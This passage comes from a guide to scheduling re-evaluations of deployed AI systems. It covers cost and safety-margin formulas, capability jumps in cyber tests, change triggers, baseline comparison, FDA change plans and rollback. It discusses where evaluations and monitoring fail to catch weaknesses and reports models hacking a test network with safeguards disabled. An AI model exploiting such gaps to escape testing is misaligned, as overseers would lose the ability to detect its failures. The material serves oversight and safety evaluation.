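The designers of the successful scores fitted them to outcomes. Johnson and colleagues used the data to estimate how much weight to give a past injury or a complaint. The CQC and its consultants chose their indicators after a broad consultation and weighted them equally, without fitting them to inspection results. Griffiths and colleagues recommend trying to fit a new combination of indicators to past inspections, but warn that the existing data may not be good enough for any combination to work.

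Fitting a risk score requires data on places the score would not have selected. OSHA had injury figures for both inspected and uninspected workplaces, and its lottery made the two groups comparable. Without such data, a bad score can look accurate. Suppose a company tests its 20 high-tier systems every quarter and never tests its 100 low-tier ones. Every failure it finds in testing will be in the high tier, even if the tiers don't reflect risk. Testing some low-tier systems at random avoids this problem.

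Incident reports can't fully replace those tests. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* points out that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that obey the rules, and misses dangerous firms that report inaccurately or whose hazards haven't yet badly hurt anyone. A new AI system with a dangerous permission and no incidents is much like a firm whose hazards haven't yet hurt anyone badly.

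Even a score that works needs regular checks, since the relationship between the indicators and the outcome can change. A good way to check is to copy the test on later OSHA lists by fitting the score to older results, freezing it, and seeing how well it predicts newer ones. The score should also be compared with a simple alternative, such as ranking systems by their serious incidents over the past few years. If an elaborate score doesn't predict better than that, the company may as well use the simple rule, which its staff can understand.

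### Testing AI tiers against results

A company should judge its AI tiers by what re-evaluations find. It has to test its predictions of the failure rate λ and the tier separately, because the tier covers only how much harm a failure could do. High-tier systems therefore needn't fail more often than low-tier ones.

Before each full evaluation, the company writes down the system's tier and the number of new serious failures it expects to find. If $t$ is the time in years since the last full evaluation and $p$ the detection probability, that number is roughly

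$$\lambda t p.$$

With a λ of 2, a gap of six months and a $p$ of one half, the company should expect to find 0.5 new failures per evaluation, or 5 in ten evaluations. If it finds 15, that is very unlikely to be chance. Either changes are going wrong more often than the company thought, or its tests catch more failures than it thought. If it finds none, λ may be too high, or the tests may be missing failures.

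To check a system's tier, reviewers estimate how much harm each failure could have done before somebody stopped it. Suppose a low-tier assistant for booking meeting rooms reveals which staff have medical appointments. A refund or correction can't undo that, so the assistant was in the wrong tier. One such case is enough reason to correct the rating and check similar systems for the same mistake. If possible, the company should not tell these reviewers the system's tier, or they may repeat the mistake of the inspectors who knew which hospitals had high risk scores.

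Comparing failure rates between tiers takes far more data than most companies have. Suppose the true rates are 22% and 9%, as for inadequate care in the top risk band of hospitals and in the rest. A company would need about 120 evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A company with 15 systems won't have that many, but it can pool results with other companies or use short tests, which cost less and so can be run more often. It should also treat its risk score as uncertain, and not wait much longer between evaluations of a low-tier system just because the few results so far look good.

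### How far the comparison with AI holds

There are far fewer AI systems than workplaces or factories. Johnson and colleagues had ten years of lists, and the hazardous-waste model was trained on nearly twenty years of records. The EU Code's drafters expected only 5 to 15 companies to be responsible for models with systemic risk. No statistical model fitted to so few cases could be reliable, so choosing what to inspect at that level has to depend mainly on judgement.

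AI systems also change much faster than workplaces. OSHA's lists relied on injury rates from two years earlier, which was already a weakness. An AI system's failures from two years ago may reflect the team's habits more than the current version's behavior.

Many AI systems share an underlying model, so their failures are not independent. If $n$ systems have results with an average correlation of $r$, they carry about as much information as

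$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent ones. For 30 systems and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. A score that appears to work across all 30 may just have picked up one weakness in one model, and it could fail as soon as the supplier releases the next version.

A shared model also makes it easier to check other systems for a known failure. A tester who finds that the model reveals personal data under a certain prompt can try that prompt within hours on every other system that uses it, whereas an inspector who finds a missing guard rail in one factory learns little about other factories. Developers can also keep old versions and run a new test on them to find out when a failure first appeared, which a factory inspector can't do.

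American workplaces in hazardous industries had to keep injury records, so researchers could count injuries even at workplaces OSHA hadn't inspected. Few AI deployers have comparable records, and some failures, like those of the benefits tool described earlier, rarely lead to complaints. Re-evaluations may be the only source of outcome data on such failures, which makes it more important to re-evaluate some systems with low risk scores.

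## Calculating the interval between full evaluations

A company can calculate the interval between full evaluations in two ways. The cost method balances the price of testing against the harm failures do before anyone finds them. It suits harm a company can repair or pay for, such as wrong refunds. The margin method starts from a limit the system must not reach, such as a dangerous level of hacking ability, and works out how soon the system could reach it. It suits catastrophic or irreversible harm.

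### Balancing the costs

Suppose a company runs a full evaluation every $T$ years and each one costs $c$. It then spends $c/T$ a year on evaluations.

Serious failures arise at the rate λ, which the company estimates from its change record. Each failure does harm worth *L* a year until it is detected, counting harm to users and bystanders as well as to the company. In the job-interview agent described earlier, critical failures may have spoiled an extra 1,100 interviews a week. If each spoiled interview wasted $17.50 of someone's time, *L* would be about $1 million.

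A failure can arise at any moment between two evaluations, so on average it waits half an interval for the next one. That evaluation finds it with probability $p$. If it doesn't, the failure lasts another whole interval, and so on. Finding it takes $1/p$ evaluations on average, so the average time undetected is

$$\frac{T}{2} + \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)T = T\left(\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

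Multiplying this by λ and $L$ gives the expected harm per year, and adding the evaluations gives the total yearly cost:

$$C(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \lambda L T\left(\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

The first term grows as the interval gets shorter, and the second as it gets longer. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

$$-\frac{c}{T^2} + \lambda L\left(\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{2}\right) = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad T = \sqrt{\frac{c}{\lambda L\left(\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{2}\right)}}.$$

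Suppose an evaluation costs $20,000, λ is 2, and each failure does $1 million of harm a year. If every evaluation finds every failure, the best interval is 52 days. If an evaluation has a 50% chance of finding each failure, the best interval is 30 days. On the 30-day schedule, evaluations and harm from undetected failures each cost about $245,000 a year. These two amounts are always equal at the best interval, so a company that spends far more on evaluations than its undetected failures cost is testing too often. Perfect tests at the same price, run every 52 days, would reduce the total from $490,000 to $283,000 a year.

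Engineers have long used this kind of calculation for equipment that can fail unnoticed. Wang, in *Delay Time Modelling*, calls a 1965 model by Barlow and Proschan perhaps the most famous of its kind. In that model, inspectors check a unit at set times, every check is instantaneous and perfect, and a failure stays hidden until the next check. A textbook chapter, *Inspection Policies*, derives the same square-root formula for perfect tests and notes that it has the same form as a classic rule for how often a shop should reorder stock. The chapter also gives an exact equation for a unit that can have only one failure at a time, which would change the 52 days to 49. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* solves a harder version in which tests take time and can miss failures.

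### How the interval responds

Because of the square root, the interval changes less than the numbers that go into it. Starting from the 30-day example:

| Change to the example | Best interval |
|---|---|
| None | 30 days |
| Each failure does four times the harm | 15 days |
| The system changes four times as often | 15 days |
| An evaluation costs four times as much | 60 days |
| New triggers catch three quarters of the failures | 60 days |

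The last row follows from the definition of λ, which counts only failures that no trigger catches. New triggers that catch three quarters of these failures reduce λ from 2 to 0.5, which doubles the interval and halves the total cost. Before lengthening the interval, the company should confirm that the new triggers work, because any failure they miss will have more time to do harm.

A system that changes four times as often needs only twice as many evaluations. With 40 changes a year, about three accumulate before each evaluation, and with 160, between six and seven do. This schedule is the cheapest, but with more changes per evaluation, testers will find it harder to tell which one caused a failure.

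The pace of change also varies over a year. *Inspection Policies* describes Keller's method, which makes the frequency of checks proportional to the square root of the current failure rate. If λ is proportional to the number of changes, a team that makes 25 changes in one quarter and 2 in the next would test about every 19 days in the first and about every 67 days in the second.

Fortunately, the calculation tolerates rough inputs. A company that waits $r$ times the best interval pays

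$$\frac{1}{2}\left(r + \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

times the lowest possible cost. Waiting twice as long as it should, or half as long, therefore costs only 25% more. The team with two failures in 40 changes could defend a λ anywhere from 0.2 to 7, which gives intervals from 94 days down to 16. If it chose 30 days and the true λ was 7, it would pay about 20% more than necessary.

A more cautious team could plan for the worst case. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* includes a "minimax" solution, which minimises the largest possible cost when nobody knows the probability of failure. In the formula above, the cost is always largest at the highest λ, so this team would test every 16 days.

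### Several systems and one budget

A company with many systems may not be able to afford the best interval for each. Let $T_i^*$ be the best interval for system $i$, and $T_i$ the interval that the company actually uses. Differentiating the two parts of the cost shows how much harm an extra dollar of testing would avert at that system:

$$\frac{\lambda_i L_i T_i^2}{c_i}\left(\frac{1}{p_i} - \frac{1}{2}\right) = \left(\frac{T_i}{T_i^*}\right)^2.$$

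If this number is higher for one system than for another, the company can reduce total harm by moving money from the second to the first. The division is best only when the number is the same for every system, which means every interval must lengthen by the same factor. That factor is the cost of the ideal schedule divided by the budget.

Suppose two systems have best intervals of 30 and 120 days, and each evaluation costs $20,000. The ideal schedule costs about $304,000 a year. With half that budget, the company should double the intervals to 60 and 240 days. It should not stop testing the less risky system to protect the other, because the untested system's failures would then do harm indefinitely. At the doubled intervals, an extra dollar spent testing either system would avert four dollars of harm, which is a good argument for a bigger budget.

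Legal limits can prevent the company from stretching both intervals equally. If the law required an evaluation of the safer system every six months, those evaluations would cost $40,000 a year, and the company could afford to test the riskier system only every 65 days.

### When repeating a test doesn't help

The cost formula's most doubtful assumption is that each evaluation has an independent chance of finding a failure. A test that misses a failure, as OpenAI's release tests missed sycophancy, will usually miss it again when repeated.

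HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, works through the problem for a safety valve, using illustrative figures. With a full test every four years, the valve has an average 3.2% chance of not working when the plant needs it. Adding a partial test every three months, which detects faults that make up just over half of the failure rate, reduces that chance to 1.5%. Running the partial test every hour would reduce it only to 1.4%, because the remaining faults still go unnoticed until the next full test.

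A detection probability of one half can therefore mean two things. *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, explains both for industrial equipment: a test may have an even chance of finding any failure that is present, or it may be able to detect only half of all failures. In the example with a λ of 2, the first meaning gives a best interval of 30 days. Under the second, if tests always find one half of the failures and never the other, testing more often helps with only one failure a year, and the best interval is 73 days.

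The invisible failures continue until a user or an accident reveals them. If that takes a year on average, they cause $1 million of harm a year, five times the combined cost of the evaluations and the other failures. The company needs different tests to find these failures, because running the current ones more often would not reveal them.

Old versions of the system can help show which meaning applies. When an evaluation finds a failure, testers can check the old version to see whether the failure was already present at the previous evaluation. If the same tests missed it then and found it now, repeating them is useful. If customers keep reporting failures that several evaluations missed, the tests probably have a blind spot.

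The formula also assumes that failures do harm at a steady rate and stay hidden until the next evaluation. Wang considers this reasonable for equipment such as fire extinguishers, but operators usually notice at once when a running machine stops. In "delay-time" models of such machines, a defect that an inspector could find appears first and causes a failure after a delay. Similarly, an AI repairs assistant could have a defect that lets it reveal tenants' addresses, but not reveal any until somebody discovers the right prompt.

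An evaluation prevents harm from a weakness only if it comes during the delay between the weakness appearing and doing harm. Suppose perfect tests run every 30 days and the delays follow an exponential distribution. If the delay averages 90 days, about 15% of weaknesses will do harm before a test finds them, rising to 83% if it averages 5 days. Real tests would do worse, since Wang found no support in the case studies of this method for assuming that inspections are perfect.

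Finally, the formula assumes that an evaluation takes no time. A company can't run one every 16 days if each takes 20 business days, the minimum that the EU Code suggests giving evaluators for most risks. The company would have to make fewer changes, add triggers or restrict what the system can do until the calculated interval is long enough to be practical.

### Why irreversible harm needs another method

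In the cost formula, a test is valuable because finding a failure sooner means fewer weeks of harm. This reasoning fails when the harm happens all at once. If the pharmacy assistant cancels an insulin order and the patient dies, only a test before the release could have helped that patient.

A schedule that minimises cost can still leave a system faulty much of the time. In the 30-day example, the system contains at least one undetected serious failure about 22% of the time. A shop might accept that in a refund tool, but a hospital could not in software that calculates doses.

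*Inspection Policies* gives an alternative method for standby generators, which is to choose the longest interval that keeps the chance of an undetected failure below a fixed limit. To keep that chance below 1% in the same example, the company would need to run a full evaluation about every 29 hours. That is hardly possible, so the company would have to stop the failures from reaching users or remove the dangerous permission.

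The formula is also hard to apply to catastrophes because there is no record from which to estimate λ or *L*. If plausible values of *L* differ by a factor of 10,000, the calculated intervals differ by a factor of 100, so the formula could give an interval of three days or ten months.

### Keeping a margin below a threshold

The margin method requires no price for a catastrophe. A developer first fixes a threshold $H$, the score at which a model needs stronger safeguards. It measures the model's current score $s$ and subtracts an allowance $m$ for abilities that the test may have failed to draw out. It then estimates $g$, the number of points by which the score grows each month, and $d$, the number of months it takes to install the safeguards. The longest safe interval, in months, is

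$$T = \frac{H - s - m}{g} - d.$$

Suppose the threshold is 60 points on a test of hacking ability and the current model scores 40. The developer allows 8 points in case its tests understate the model's ability, which leaves a margin of 12. If the score rises by 2 points a month, that margin could be gone in six months. Installing safeguards takes two months, so the next evaluation must take place within four.

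If the score at that evaluation is 48, as expected, the remaining 4 points of margin will last two months, so the developer has to start installing the safeguards immediately. If the evaluation takes a month to run and interpret, $d$ should also include that month, and the original interval should have been three months.

The allowance for weak testing, $m$, is hard to set. A developer can test the same model twice, first with its ordinary methods and then with the best scaffold, prompts and token limit it can find. The difference between the two results is a minimum for $m$, because outsiders may later find better methods.

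Errors in the growth rate matter much more than they do in the cost method:

| Growth per month | Longest interval |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 10 months |
| 2 points | 4 months |
| 3 points | 2 months |
| 4 points | 1 month |
| 6 points | None: install safeguards now |

In this method, a growth rate only 50% higher halves the interval, whereas in the cost method λ has to quadruple to halve it. The developer should therefore use the highest growth rate it considers plausible. It can also measure growth against something other than time. For example, Anthropic's former rule was to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute.

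The limit can be an error rate instead of a dangerous capability. A pharmacy chain might decide that pharmacists must take over cancellations if the assistant gets more than 10 in 100,000 wrong. Suppose the chain measures 3 errors per 100,000, allows another 3 for sampling error, expects the rate to rise by 1 a month and needs a month to arrange the staff. It should test again within three months. The assistant may also make mistakes that cost little, such as sending the wrong delivery time, and the chain can use the cost method for those. It should follow the shorter of the two intervals.

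### When capability jumps

The margin method works only if growth is reasonably steady, and recent evidence shows that growth can be very uneven. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) described tests of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The next generation, GPT-6 Astra, broke in on all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so on all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

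A developer that had tracked hacking ability by success on this network would have recorded a score of zero, with no sign of growth. The formula would then have given an infinite interval, but the score rose to 100% one generation later.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do. But disabling the safeguards doesn't affect the comparison between generations, because AISI did so for all three models.

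Part of the jump may come from the all-or-nothing scoring, which can turn a fairly modest improvement at each step into a large improvement in the success rate. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 1% of attacks, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete about 82%.

Tests with many separate tasks can give an earlier warning. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing company Irregular, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 hacking challenges (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). Growth was rapid on this measure too, but the older model's score was already well above zero, so a developer could have seen that it had relevant skills.

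Once a model passes every run, its success rate can't show further progress, but time and cost still can. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on AISI's network took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The two models were released only about ten weeks apart. The National's *OpenAI unveils world’s most intelligent model Astra with cyber security in focus* (2026) dates the first release to early September, and the second followed in mid-November.

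Twelve runs at $168 each cost about $2,000, so the price of running such a test doesn't justify waiting months between evaluations. Creating a sufficiently difficult test takes much longer than running one. AISI spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to challenge models for a lot longer than it did. A developer that uses the margin method therefore has to start building its next test well before a model masters the current one.

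A fixed schedule also gives less protection when scores rise in jumps. Suppose growth of 2 points a month consists of one new model every six months, each scoring 12 points higher than the last. The average rate is the same, but the next model will use up the entire 12-point margin at once. If the company releases it the day after a scheduled evaluation of the old model, the four-month interval offers no protection.

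The developer therefore has to test each new model before release, using the largest plausible jump between versions instead of average monthly growth. If the test can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, the developer should install the safeguards before releasing it. Such a test can give a useful warning, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for hacking ability, but before releasing Astra it announced that it could not rule out the "Critical" level, which roughly means that a model can attack well-defended targets without human help. AISI's later results supported the higher rating.

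Scheduled evaluations are still necessary between releases, because fine-tuning, better scaffolds and larger token allowances can gradually use up the margin by which a model passed its earlier evaluation.

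## Deciding which changes require a test at once

Some changes require a test before the next scheduled evaluation. Suppose a pharmacy chain evaluates its assistant every 30 days, and the day after one evaluation an engineer lets the assistant cancel orders. If the chain tested only on schedule, the assistant would be able to cancel customers' orders for 29 days before anyone tested that ability.

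Testing only when something changes doesn't work either, because somebody has to notice the change. Suppliers alter models without announcing it, attackers find new tricks, and automatic alarms can miss what they are meant to catch. In *AEGIS*, a proposed system for managing updates to medical AI, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) tested an alarm meant to go off when patients' data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. When given data from a different hospital, the alarm never went off with batches of 100 patients, went off 11% of the time with batches of 200, and always went off with batches of 500. A small clinic could take a long time to see enough patients to trigger such an alarm.

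A company therefore needs both a calendar and triggers, and should act on whichever comes first. If the last full evaluation was at time $t_0$, the interval is $T$, and the first event that calls for a full evaluation comes at time $t_1$, the next one is due at

$$\min(t_0 + T,\; t_1).$$

Suppose a system with a six-month interval passes a full evaluation on 1 March. The next is due by 1 September. If the company adds a tool and the system passes another full evaluation on 10 June, the deadline moves to 10 December. Short tests don't move the deadline, because otherwise a team that ran one every month would never have to do a full evaluation again.

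### The decision table

The table lists the minimum testing each change needs before release. In the last two rows, the system is already live, so the company should start the test immediately.

| Change | Low tier | Medium tier | High tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base model | Short test | Full evaluation | Full evaluation |
| Fine-tune | Short test | Short test | Full evaluation |
| Prompt edit | No test | Short test | Short test |
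| New tool or permission | Short test | Full evaluation | Full evaluation |
| More computing power per answer | No test | Short test | Full evaluation |
| Weakened safeguard | Short test | Full evaluation | Full evaluation |
| New user group | Short test | Short test | Full evaluation |
| Serious incident | Short test | Short test | Full evaluation |
| New attack or test method | No test | Short test | Short test |

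The applicable tier is the one the system will have after the change. If a release combines several changes, the strictest cell applies. A worrying result in a short test leads to a full evaluation. Changes that need no test still go in the change record.

These cells are judgements, and some are close calls. After fine-tuning in the medium tier, a short test is enough if it covers every kind of behaviour the company relies on, including the safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, which is a reason to require a full evaluation in this tier too. But the company can repair the harm in this tier, and a team that fine-tunes every month would have a full evaluation running almost all the time.

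A system that gains a new tool needs a full evaluation, even in the medium tier. Short tests compare a new version with the baseline, and the baseline has no results for tasks it couldn't do without the tool. Testers can reuse earlier results that still apply, so this evaluation will often cost less than the first one.

The table is less strict about prompt edits in the high tier than the Grok incident might suggest, because a team that makes 26 edits a year can't run 26 full evaluations if each takes a month. The short test should focus on the worst failures, such as a wrong dose. An edit that loosens an instruction against such a failure counts as a weakened safeguard, even if it changes only a few words.

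More computing power can take a model past a dangerous-capability threshold, so the high tier requires a full evaluation. A company can avoid most of these evaluations by testing at the highest token limit it expects to allow. It can then raise the limit up to that point without another test.

A new user group can make old results irrelevant even if the software hasn't changed. If a hospital extends the chemotherapy assistant from children to adults, it will have to handle doses, kidney problems and drug combinations that the earlier tests didn't include. A low-tier assistant for booking meeting rooms needs only a short test before a second office starts using it, mainly to check the local room names and languages.

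A new attack needs only a short test, even in the high tier, because testers can try it on the live system within hours. If the attack fails, a full evaluation would add little. If it works, the company should treat it as a serious incident. In the high tier, an incident means that the conclusion behind the decision to deploy was at least partly wrong, and other conclusions may rest on the same mistake.

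### Retesting only what a change affects

Partial retesting means repeating only the tests whose results a change could have altered. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends it for minor changes to robots, and a renewed evaluation of the whole system when a change affects its core behaviour or what it can physically do. To retest in this way, a company has to prepare in advance:

1. It lists the claims on which its decision to deploy rests, with the test, version and date behind each one.
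2. It notes which parts of the system each claim depends on.
3. When a part changes, it retests every claim that depends on that part. The other results keep their original dates.

The second step is the difficult one. For example, we might claim that the pharmacy assistant can't cancel more than one order a day and that it doesn't advise customers on doses. If ordinary code outside the model blocks the second cancellation, the first claim should still hold with a new model, unless that model can get around the block, for instance by emailing the warehouse. The second claim depends on how the model behaves, so any change to the weights puts it in doubt.

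Changes to the weights can affect any behaviour, as the fine-tuning experiments described earlier showed, so nobody can know in advance which claims will be unaffected. After such a change, testers can run fewer tests of each claim but shouldn't skip any claim altogether. The same caution applies to changes to the prompt, because the model reads the whole prompt before every answer.

Partial retesting is safest when a change affects only ordinary software, not the model. If the pharmacy chain replaces the screen that displays order histories, it can retest the display without repeating the tests about doses. If it replaces the order database, it should also retest anything the model decides after reading from it.

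Reasoning about a system's design can't replace testing it. Reynolds cites companies that advertised their legal-research tools as free of invented answers because the tools looked up real documents. A later evaluation found invented answers on more than 17% of queries. An engineer who reasons that an edit "can't affect" privacy may be making the same kind of mistake.

Testing two parts separately also doesn't show that they work together. More generally, Reynolds says that good evidence for each step of an argument doesn't guarantee the whole argument, because the steps may concern different systems, users or conditions. Suppose testers approve a new calendar tool with the old prompt, and a new prompt with the old tool. They still haven't tested the new tool with the new prompt, which is the version customers will get.

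### Comparing with the baseline version

Small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose an assistant gets 2% of requests wrong, and the company rejects any update that raises this failure rate by more than 1 percentage point. Ten updates each add 0.3 points. If testers compare each update with its predecessor, all ten pass, and the failure rate rises to 5%. If they compare each one with the baseline version, the fourth update fails, because it brings the total increase to 1.2 points.

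In general, if $f_k$ is the failure rate after update $k$ and $\delta$ is the limit, a rule based on predecessors requires only

$$f_k - f_{k-1} \le \delta,$$

which lets the rate rise by as much as $n\delta$ over $n$ updates. A rule based on the baseline requires

$$f_k - f_0 \le \delta,$$

so the total can never exceed the limit, however many updates there are. Small increases are also hard to distinguish from chance, and a test too weak to detect a rise of 0.3 points may still detect one of 3.

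Afdideh and colleagues' experiments include a gradual decline of this kind. They repeatedly retrained a model that outlines brain tumours on scans, and scored its outlines from 0 to 1. The best version they released scored 0.742. The next five scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698, all above the safety minimum of 0.676. A rule that allowed a drop of 0.02 from the previous version would have accepted all five. Their system compared each one with the last released version and rejected them all. Scores varied widely between patients, so some of these changes may be noise, but the last version was 0.044 below the best.

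Testers should compare each new version with the version now in use as well as with the fixed baseline. In the same experiment, the baseline score was 0.726, and a drop of up to 0.05 was allowed. A version scoring 0.714 would have passed, even though users would have lost an improvement they already had. Comparing with the version in use also helps testers find which change caused a problem.

The baseline moves whenever a new version passes a full evaluation, so the same slow decline can happen from one baseline to the next. If the failure rate rises by 0.9 points before each of five full evaluations, it ends up 4.5 points higher without ever exceeding a 1-point limit. The company therefore also needs an absolute limit on the failure rate, which it sets when it first deploys the system and can raise only by an explicit decision.

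All this requires a baseline that testers can still run. A company that controls its model's weights can store them with the prompt, tools and settings. A company that rents a model may lose access when the supplier retires it, so it should save the baseline's answers to every test. Saved answers are less useful than a working baseline because testers can't run new tests on them.

### Change plans approved in advance

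Medical regulators can approve some changes in advance. Normally, a company that sells an AI medical device in the United States needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the company to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes in it without a new submission. This can avoid months of review, since the FDA took a median of 162 days to clear the AI devices it authorised in 2024, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025).

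The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts of a plan:

- a description of each planned change, including how often the maker expects to update the device and whether the update will be automatic
- a protocol for carrying out and testing the changes, covering data, retraining, performance tests with pass marks, and the release of updates
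- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination

The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The tests should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If a change fails its tests and the maker can't fix the problem, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change.

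In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the software to give fewer false alarms and release the update without asking the FDA again, provided that it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. But if the retrained software turns out to predict emergencies, the maker must file a new submission before advertising that ability.

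A change in the method of testing can also require a new submission. In another example, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but needs a new submission because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. Departing from a plan can make a device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or go to court.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that followed this pattern. The updated system, Fibresolve, helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same overall accuracy targets as the original, and its makers checked that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

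The FDA's reissued guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the three parts. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan doesn't give a maker blanket permission for new uses, unrestricted replacement of the model or learning without supervision. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the EU's exemption for planned changes doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be.

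Few makers have used these plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. Almarie and colleagues counted 28 among the 168 devices authorised in 2024 alone (16.7%). *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. These counts can't all be right, since the 28 plans in 2024 and 22 radiology plans in 2025 add up to 50, more than the 43 reported for all three years. Inconsistent public records are part of the reason. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices, the FDA's database didn't match its summary of the device.

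Use of these plans is probably growing, at least in radiology. But these studies counted plans and checked their paperwork, so they can't show whether devices with plans fail less often. The radiology review also found no mention in the public summaries of continuous performance monitoring or a predefined level of drift that would trigger retraining.

### A change plan for an AI agent

A company could write a similar plan for an AI agent. The plan would save the company from seeking a fresh approval for each change, but not from testing it. For a shop's medium-tier agent that answers questions and issues refunds, one entry might read:

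"The team may fine-tune the model on questions about new products at most once a month. Before releasing a new version, the team runs a short test of every claim and compares the results with those of the baseline and the live version. The rate of wrong refunds may be no more than 1 percentage point above the baseline. The new version goes to 5% of customers for a week, then to everyone. To undo the change, the team restores the previous weights."

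Other entries could cover rewording the prompt, adding a read-only source of product information and raising the token limit up to the highest level tested. The plan should also list the changes it excludes, such as a new base model, a higher refund limit, a new group of users or a weaker filter. Someone outside the team should approve the plan.

The approach suits agents less well than medical devices. A device that reads X-rays has a narrow task, and experts can mark most of its answers right or wrong. An agent can combine its tools in ways that no plan lists. With 20 tools there are 190 pairs, but the plan's tests might cover each tool only by itself. A plan for an agent should limit what the agent can do as well as what engineers can change, for instance by capping the total refunds the agent can issue in a day.

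A fixed test protocol is another weakness, because attacks on agents change too quickly for last year's tests to be enough. But fixing the protocol also prevents a maker from choosing an easier test after seeing the results, so the plan could let testers add tests at any time but require approval to remove or relax one.

A company's own plan also has no regulator to review or enforce it. The FDA can reject a vague plan and punish a manufacturer that ignores its plan, but a company that breaks a plan it wrote for itself may face no consequences. The plan can cover only changes that the company controls. If a supplier replaces the underlying model, the plan's tests may still be useful, but its permission to release without a new approval shouldn't apply.

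### Emergency fixes and rollback

An emergency fix is also a change, and engineers make it in a hurry. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends protecting people first after an incident, then preserving the evidence, finding the causes, correcting them, and testing the correction before returning the system to service.

The fastest way to protect people is usually to remove a permission or feature and have staff do that part of the work, which is generally safer than a hasty repair. Suppose the housing association's repairs assistant starts revealing tenants' addresses. An engineer could quickly add a filter that blocks every message containing an address, but then tenants couldn't confirm where the plumber should go. Even the most urgent fix needs quick checks that it stops the failure and that ordinary use still works.

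In the low and medium tiers, a company can release a fix after those checks and finish the test that the table requires within, say, five working days. If the fix hasn't passed by then, the software should withdraw it automatically, since people tend to forget about a fix that seems to work. The affected feature should then stay off until a tested fix is ready. In the high tier, the company should release a fix before its evaluation is complete only if the fix removes an ability or restores a version that has already passed a full evaluation. Otherwise, the feature should stay off until the evaluation is complete.

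The FDA suggests that makers consider in advance whether they need criteria and a plan for rollback, which means returning to an earlier version. The company has to restore the whole configuration, because nobody has tested the old weights with the new prompt and tools. The old version may also misread records or memories stored by the newer one. Practising a rollback on a copy of the system, perhaps at each full evaluation, will reveal most of these problems.

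Returning to an earlier version isn't always safe. If the emergency is a new attack, the old version may be just as vulnerable. Afdideh and colleagues' system therefore checks separately whether the new version is fit for release and whether the one in use is still safe. At some point in both experiments, it rejected the new version and raised an alarm about the old one. A company in that position has to restrict its AI system or switch it off.

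Returning to the baseline version doesn't restart the interval. If that version passed its full evaluation five months ago, the evidence for it is still five months old.

### When the supplier changes the model without notice

A business that rents a model may learn of a change only from its own checks or customers' complaints. Until the supplier explains what it did, the business should allow for the largest possible change, a new base model.

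The cause may also be harmless, so the business should first run a short test of every claim, on the same day if possible, and compare the results with the baseline's saved answers. A low-tier system can stay live during the test. For a high-tier system, the business should immediately revoke permission to take irreversible actions. It should restore that permission only after a full evaluation, or after the supplier has confirmed a harmless cause and the short test has shown no difference from the baseline.

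A business usually can't roll back a change its supplier makes to a model, because the supplier controls the old version. It needs to arrange a fallback beforehand: a dated version that the supplier promises not to alter, a second supplier's model, or staff who can take over the work. A second model needs its own evaluations, and one last tested a year ago offers little assurance in an emergency.

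A business can prevent many of these difficulties more easily by contract. It should ask for fixed versions, notice of every change to the model or its safeguards, and access to the old version for long enough to evaluate the new one. If a full evaluation takes 20 business days, two weeks' notice is too short. A small customer may not get these terms. For a high-tier system, it should then choose another supplier or run an open-weight model on servers it controls. Running the model itself prevents silent changes to the weights, but the business must then maintain the model and its safeguards.

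## Deciding how much to test

The pharmacy chain's change record lists a short test of 200 conversations with no wrong cancellations. An assistant that wrongly cancelled an order in one conversation out of 100 would have a 13% chance of passing this test. The number of trials a test needs depends on how rare the failure is, and on whether the company wants to rule it out or to compare two versions.

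### How many trials a clean result needs

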